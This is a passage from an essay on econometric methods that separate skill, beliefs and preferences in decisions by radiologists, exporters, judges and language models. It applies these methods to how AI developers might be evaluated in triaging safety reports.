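Doctors show the same pattern. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) uses 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals to study why some radiologists diagnose pneumonia much more often than others. Most earlier research had assumed that doctors who make different decisions about similar patients differ only in their preferences.

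The comparison depends on radiologists seeing similar patients. Hospitals typically gave each X-ray to the next available radiologist, so within a given hospital and time of day, chance largely decided who read it. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 patient characteristics, which were good predictors of whether a patient would be diagnosed but poor predictors of which radiologist the patient got. Some imbalance remained in the full sample of 104 hospital sites, but it was negligible in 44 of them, where the main result was even stronger.

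The researchers couldn't tell whether a treated patient had actually had pneumonia, because antibiotics would have cured it. They could see only the misses, which they defined as patients sent home without a diagnosis who came back with pneumonia within ten days. A patient's chance of being diagnosed was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. The chance of a miss was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% with one at the 90th.

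Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If they were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. Chan and colleagues could therefore rank some pairs by skill without knowing anyone's preferences. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients than another and also misses more cases must be less skilled. The same is true of one who diagnoses two fewer patients per hundred but misses three more, because withholding two diagnoses can add at most two misses.

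Measuring preferences took a stronger assumption, that the signal a radiologist gets from an X-ray and the patient's true condition follow a joint bell curve. Each combination of diagnosis rate and miss rate then fits only one level of skill and one preference. In this model, a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia when

probability of pneumonia ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

where β is how many times worse the radiologist considers a miss than a needless diagnosis. The average β was 6.71, which means diagnosing at a probability of about 13%. It ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th. Skill, measured as the correlation between signal and condition, averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 to 0.93.

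Chan and colleagues then simulated giving every radiologist the same skill, which reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences instead reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on misses. Requiring every radiologist to use the same cutoff would have left patients worse off, because less skilled radiologists have good reason to diagnose more readily. A regulator that required every AI developer to apply the same cutoff to reports could cause harm in the same way.

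Assuming that decision-makers differ only in their preferences led to an absurd result. Researchers often treat the chance assignment of a lenient or strict decision-maker as a natural experiment. Here, that method implies that diagnosing pneumonia and prescribing antibiotics makes a patient more likely to return with untreated pneumonia. The data passed the usual checks for using the method, so a researcher who did not look at skill would have had little warning that the method was unsuitable.

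*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* applies the separation measure from the example above to six people examining images of salivary glands. Their separations ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the two examiners with the lowest were also the most willing to call a growth malignant. Six examiners are too few to show a general pattern, but the result fits what the radiologists did.

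What Chan and colleagues call skill may partly reflect effort as well as information, because the more skilled radiologists spent more time on their reports. An AI developer may likewise sort reports badly because it chose not to pay for people who could sort them well.

### What exporting firms know

Economists can sometimes test whether a company knew a particular fact without seeing its documents. Dickstein and Morales (2018) did this in *What Do Exporters Know?* for Chilean chemical and food companies deciding where to export between 1995 and 2005. In their model, a company enters a foreign market if a fifth of the revenue it expects there covers the fixed cost of entry. The researchers could estimate the revenue each company would have earned, but not the revenue it had expected.

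Their test relies on the fact that people who use a piece of information well don't make errors that the same information could have predicted. If a company knew a fact Z, then

average of (actual revenue − expected revenue), given Z, = 0

If companies regularly expect too little revenue from markets that grew last year, they evidently didn't know about the growth or didn't use it. Researchers can't observe expected revenue, so Dickstein and Morales used the companies' choices and actual revenue to derive inequalities that must hold at some level of entry costs if the companies knew a given piece of information. If no level of entry costs satisfies the inequalities, they reject the hypothesis that the companies knew that information.

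The data were consistent with large companies knowing last year's conditions in each foreign market, even when they had not exported the year before. Most tests rejected that hypothesis for small companies. A failure to reject is weaker evidence than a rejection, because there may be too little data to detect ignorance.

The method assumes that companies maximise expected profit, that their forecasts are right on average, and that the part of the entry cost researchers can't see follows a known type of distribution. A rejection could mean that one of these assumptions is false, so Dickstein and Morales repeated the test with different facts and kept the rest of the model the same. For AI developers, the assumption about forecasts is the doubtful one. A developer that has persuaded itself that its product is safe will make predictable errors even about facts it has received, and researchers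 using the test would mistake its motivated belief for ignorance.

Wrong assumptions about knowledge also distort estimates of cost. When Dickstein and Morales assumed that chemical companies could foresee their revenue perfectly, they estimated the average cost of entering Argentina at $868,000. When they assumed only that the companies knew at least three basic facts, the estimate fell to between $79,500 and $102,600. If a company stayed out of a market that turned out well, a researcher who assumes perfect foresight has to suppose that a large cost kept it out. Someone who assumes that a developer always knew which reports were serious will similarly overestimate its costs or its indifference.

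Better information would not necessarily lead to more action. Dickstein and Morales estimated that telling poorly informed chemical companies about last year's market conditions would reduce the number of markets they entered by 3.5% to 5.7% but raise total exports by 6.4% to 9.5%. The companies would make fewer mistakes about which markets to enter. Similarly, a developer that got better at triaging safety reports might act on fewer of them and prevent more harm.

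### Judges who misrank defendants

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) asks whether any set of values could explain a person's decisions if their beliefs were accurate, rather than testing for a particular fact. If none could, the person must be making mistakes. The main example is judges in New York City who decided between 2008 and 2013 which defendants to release before trial. In the simplest version, a judge wants to detain people who would fail to appear in court and release everyone else.

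The test requires two assumptions. The first is that some characteristics of defendants affect only the judge's prediction and not how much the judge minds each kind of error. For example, a judge may be harsher towards one race, but a history of missed court dates matters only because it predicts more missed dates. The second is some limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear, since nobody observes what they would have done. Without both assumptions, some set of values can explain almost any record of decisions.

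Because judges are assigned at random, they see similar defendants, so a lenient judge's record limits how many of the defendants detained by a stricter judge would have failed to appear. Suppose the lenient judge releases 95 of 100 defendants, and six fail to appear. Even if all five detained defendants would also have failed to appear, the total is at most 11. The stricter judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants, and three fail to appear. That leaves at most eight of the 40 detained defendants, or 20%, who would have failed to appear if released.

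Among defendants whom the judge has no reason to value differently, accurate beliefs then require

highest r ≤ lowest d

where r is the share of a group's released defendants who failed to appear, and d is the largest possible share of a group's detained defendants who would have. If the stricter judge also released a group in which 30% failed to appear, the judge detained safer people than some of those released. No level of strictness explains that. Judges may also learn things in court that nobody records, and the test allows for this.

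Rambachan found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. They reacted too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. The true share may be higher, because a judge can pass the test and still make mistakes that the limits are too loose to reveal.

An investigator could use the test to show that a developer misjudges reports, whatever its values, but it is hard to find a characteristic that affects only predictions. A researcher's track record may not qualify. A report from someone who is usually right is more likely to be serious, but a well-known researcher can also attract publicity, which gives the developer another reason to act.

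### Asking for beliefs and decisions separately

These methods all infer beliefs from behaviour because doctors, companies and judges seldom state a probability for each case. Language models can provide these probabilities thousands of times. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used such stated probabilities to infer the preferences behind medical decisions by GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

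The researchers gave each model descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. In one conversation they asked for the probability of illness. In another they asked for a decision, which could be "ill", "not ill" or to defer. They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions, given the probabilities. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are

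- "ill": (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- "not ill": p × cost of a miss
- defer: a fixed cost

Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 10, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5. The choice with the lowest expected penalty is "not ill" when p is below 5%, "ill" when it is above 50%, and deferral in between. Yamin and colleagues inferred the penalties from choices like these, allowing for some randomness. Only the ratios between penalties matter, because doubling every penalty changes none of the decisions.

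The fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the models to state their costs directly, the answers accounted for only 24% to 60%. The estimates did not depend much on the exact probabilities, since adding random errors of about 10% to the probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%. The gap between stated and fitted costs would probably be at least as large for companies, because they usually write their statements of values for an audience.

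When Yamin and colleagues included a probability in the question, the models deferred less, as though deferring had become less attractive. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier answer. Supplying the information had changed the models' apparent preferences as well as their beliefs, which makes it harder to separate information from values. Executives might also decide differently once someone puts a number on a risk they already knew about.

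Preferences measured in one setting may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences inferred from simple questions did not consistently explain how language models behaved when the outcome depended on what others did. AI developers make many of their safety decisions in that kind of setting, while competing with close rivals.

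### What an investigator would need from developers

Nobody appears to have applied these methods to AI developers' handling of reports. Anyone who tried would first need comparable reports. Developers sell different products, and their published scope rules influence what researchers send them. A developer that excludes jailbreaks may receive mostly ordinary security flaws, which are easier to judge. It would be fairer to compare how developers handle copies of the same reports, about flaws that many products share. If a bounty platform gave each new report to the next available reviewer, its records would resemble those of the hospitals, but they could be used only to compare reviewers, not developers.

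The investigator would also have to learn later which reports were serious. Once a developer fixes a flaw, it can no longer do the harm that would show it was serious, just as a patient who took antibiotics can no longer develop obvious pneumonia. But with software, testers can often run the old version and try the attack. For dismissed reports, the investigator can look for later incidents or have the reports graded by outside experts who don't know what the developer decided. The grades will partly reflect the experts' own idea of seriousness.

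Finally, the investigator would need the developer's triage records. The public mostly sees announced fixes, which don't show how many serious reports a developer dismissed or how much time it spent on harmless ones. A regulator or court could demand the records, and a developer that wanted to show its diligence could volunteer them.

The reliability of the comparison also depends on the number of serious reports. With 100 of them, chance can move A's estimated separation by about 0.35 in either direction, so the gap between A and C is clear. With ten serious reports and 90 harmless ones, chance could easily produce the same gap. The methods therefore suit common problems such as data leaks and hijacked agents. They are not much use for studying warnings of catastrophe, since no developer will ever have 100 confirmed cases.

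### What a threshold still mixes together

Even with perfect records, the difference between A's threshold of 6.5% and B's of 33% has several possible causes. Under the decision rule used earlier, a developer acts when p × (L × w + F) is at least C. With the harm L again set to 100, each row of the table gives approximately the thresholds in the example.

| What differs | Developer A | Developer B |
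|---|---|---|
| Values | Weight 0.38, cost 2.5 | Weight 0.075, cost 2.5 |
| Cost of acting | Weight 0.38, cost 2.5 | Weight 0.38, cost 12.8 |
| Incentives | Weight 0.075, cost 2.5, expects to pay 31 if harm occurs | Weight 0.075, cost 2.5, expects to pay nothing |
| Beliefs about reports in general | Weight 0.38, cost 2.5, thinks 10% are serious | Weight 0.38, cost 2.5, thinks 1.5% are serious |

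In the last row, B reads each report as well as A does and cares just as much, but it starts out wrongly believing that hardly any reports are serious. The investigator knows the true share is 10% and calculates that B's threshold for acting is about a third, but B actually acts whenever it thinks the probability is above about 6.5%. Chan and colleagues note a related problem with their own measure, which is that what they call preferences could include outside incentives or radiologists' mistaken beliefs about their own skill.

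An investigator can check the last row by asking each developer, before it sees a batch of reports, what share it expects to be serious. Manski's advice on measuring expectations applies to this question, which is less threatening than one about a particular hazard. Engineering records can show what typical fixes cost. If B's threshold fell from 33% to 10% in the month a new fine took effect, while its separation stayed at 2.0 and its fixes cost the same, the fine would be a much more likely cause than a sudden change in how much B cared.
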